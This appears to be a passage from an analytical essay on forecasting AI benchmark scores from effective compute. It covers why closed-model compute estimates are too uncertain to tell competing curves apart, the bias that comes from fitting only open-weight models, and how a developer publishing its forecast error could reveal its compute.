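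Suppose a closed model comes out at the end of 2028 and solves 80% of the tasks. Outsiders think its developer used between 10^27 and 10^28 FLOP, and that methods have become between 9 and 36 times as efficient since 2026. Its effective compute is then between about 10^28 and 10^29.6 FLOP. The fitted curve gives scores from 74% to 94% for that range, so the 80% result is consistent with the curve.

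It would also fit a much more pessimistic curve. If models needed ten times as much compute to reach each score, the same estimates would give a range of 49% to 85%. The forecaster could not tell the two curves apart, although the dates they predict differ by more than a year if compute grows fivefold a year and methods stay the same.

The forecaster can still score a dated forecast, such as the 42% for the end of 2027, without this information. But if the forecast is wrong, he can't look up the developer's compute to see whether his projection caused the miss. He must also avoid compute estimates derived from a model's benchmark scores, since these assume the relationship he is trying to test.

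Using models with published compute avoids the problem, but these models may not be typical. Whitfill and colleagues used open-weight families, and Zhang and colleagues could include only those closed models whose compute was known. A curve that fits open-weight models at 10^25 FLOP could be wrong for closed models with a hundred times as much compute, where the forecast matters most.

A developer could score the curve privately, since it knows its own compute, but publishing the error could reveal that compute. If a model with end-2026 methods scores 62% and its developer reports that the curve was 12 points too low, anyone with the curve can work out that it predicted 50%, which corresponds to 10^27 FLOP. The developer would have to report something less exact, such as the average error over several models, and outsiders would have to trust the calculation.
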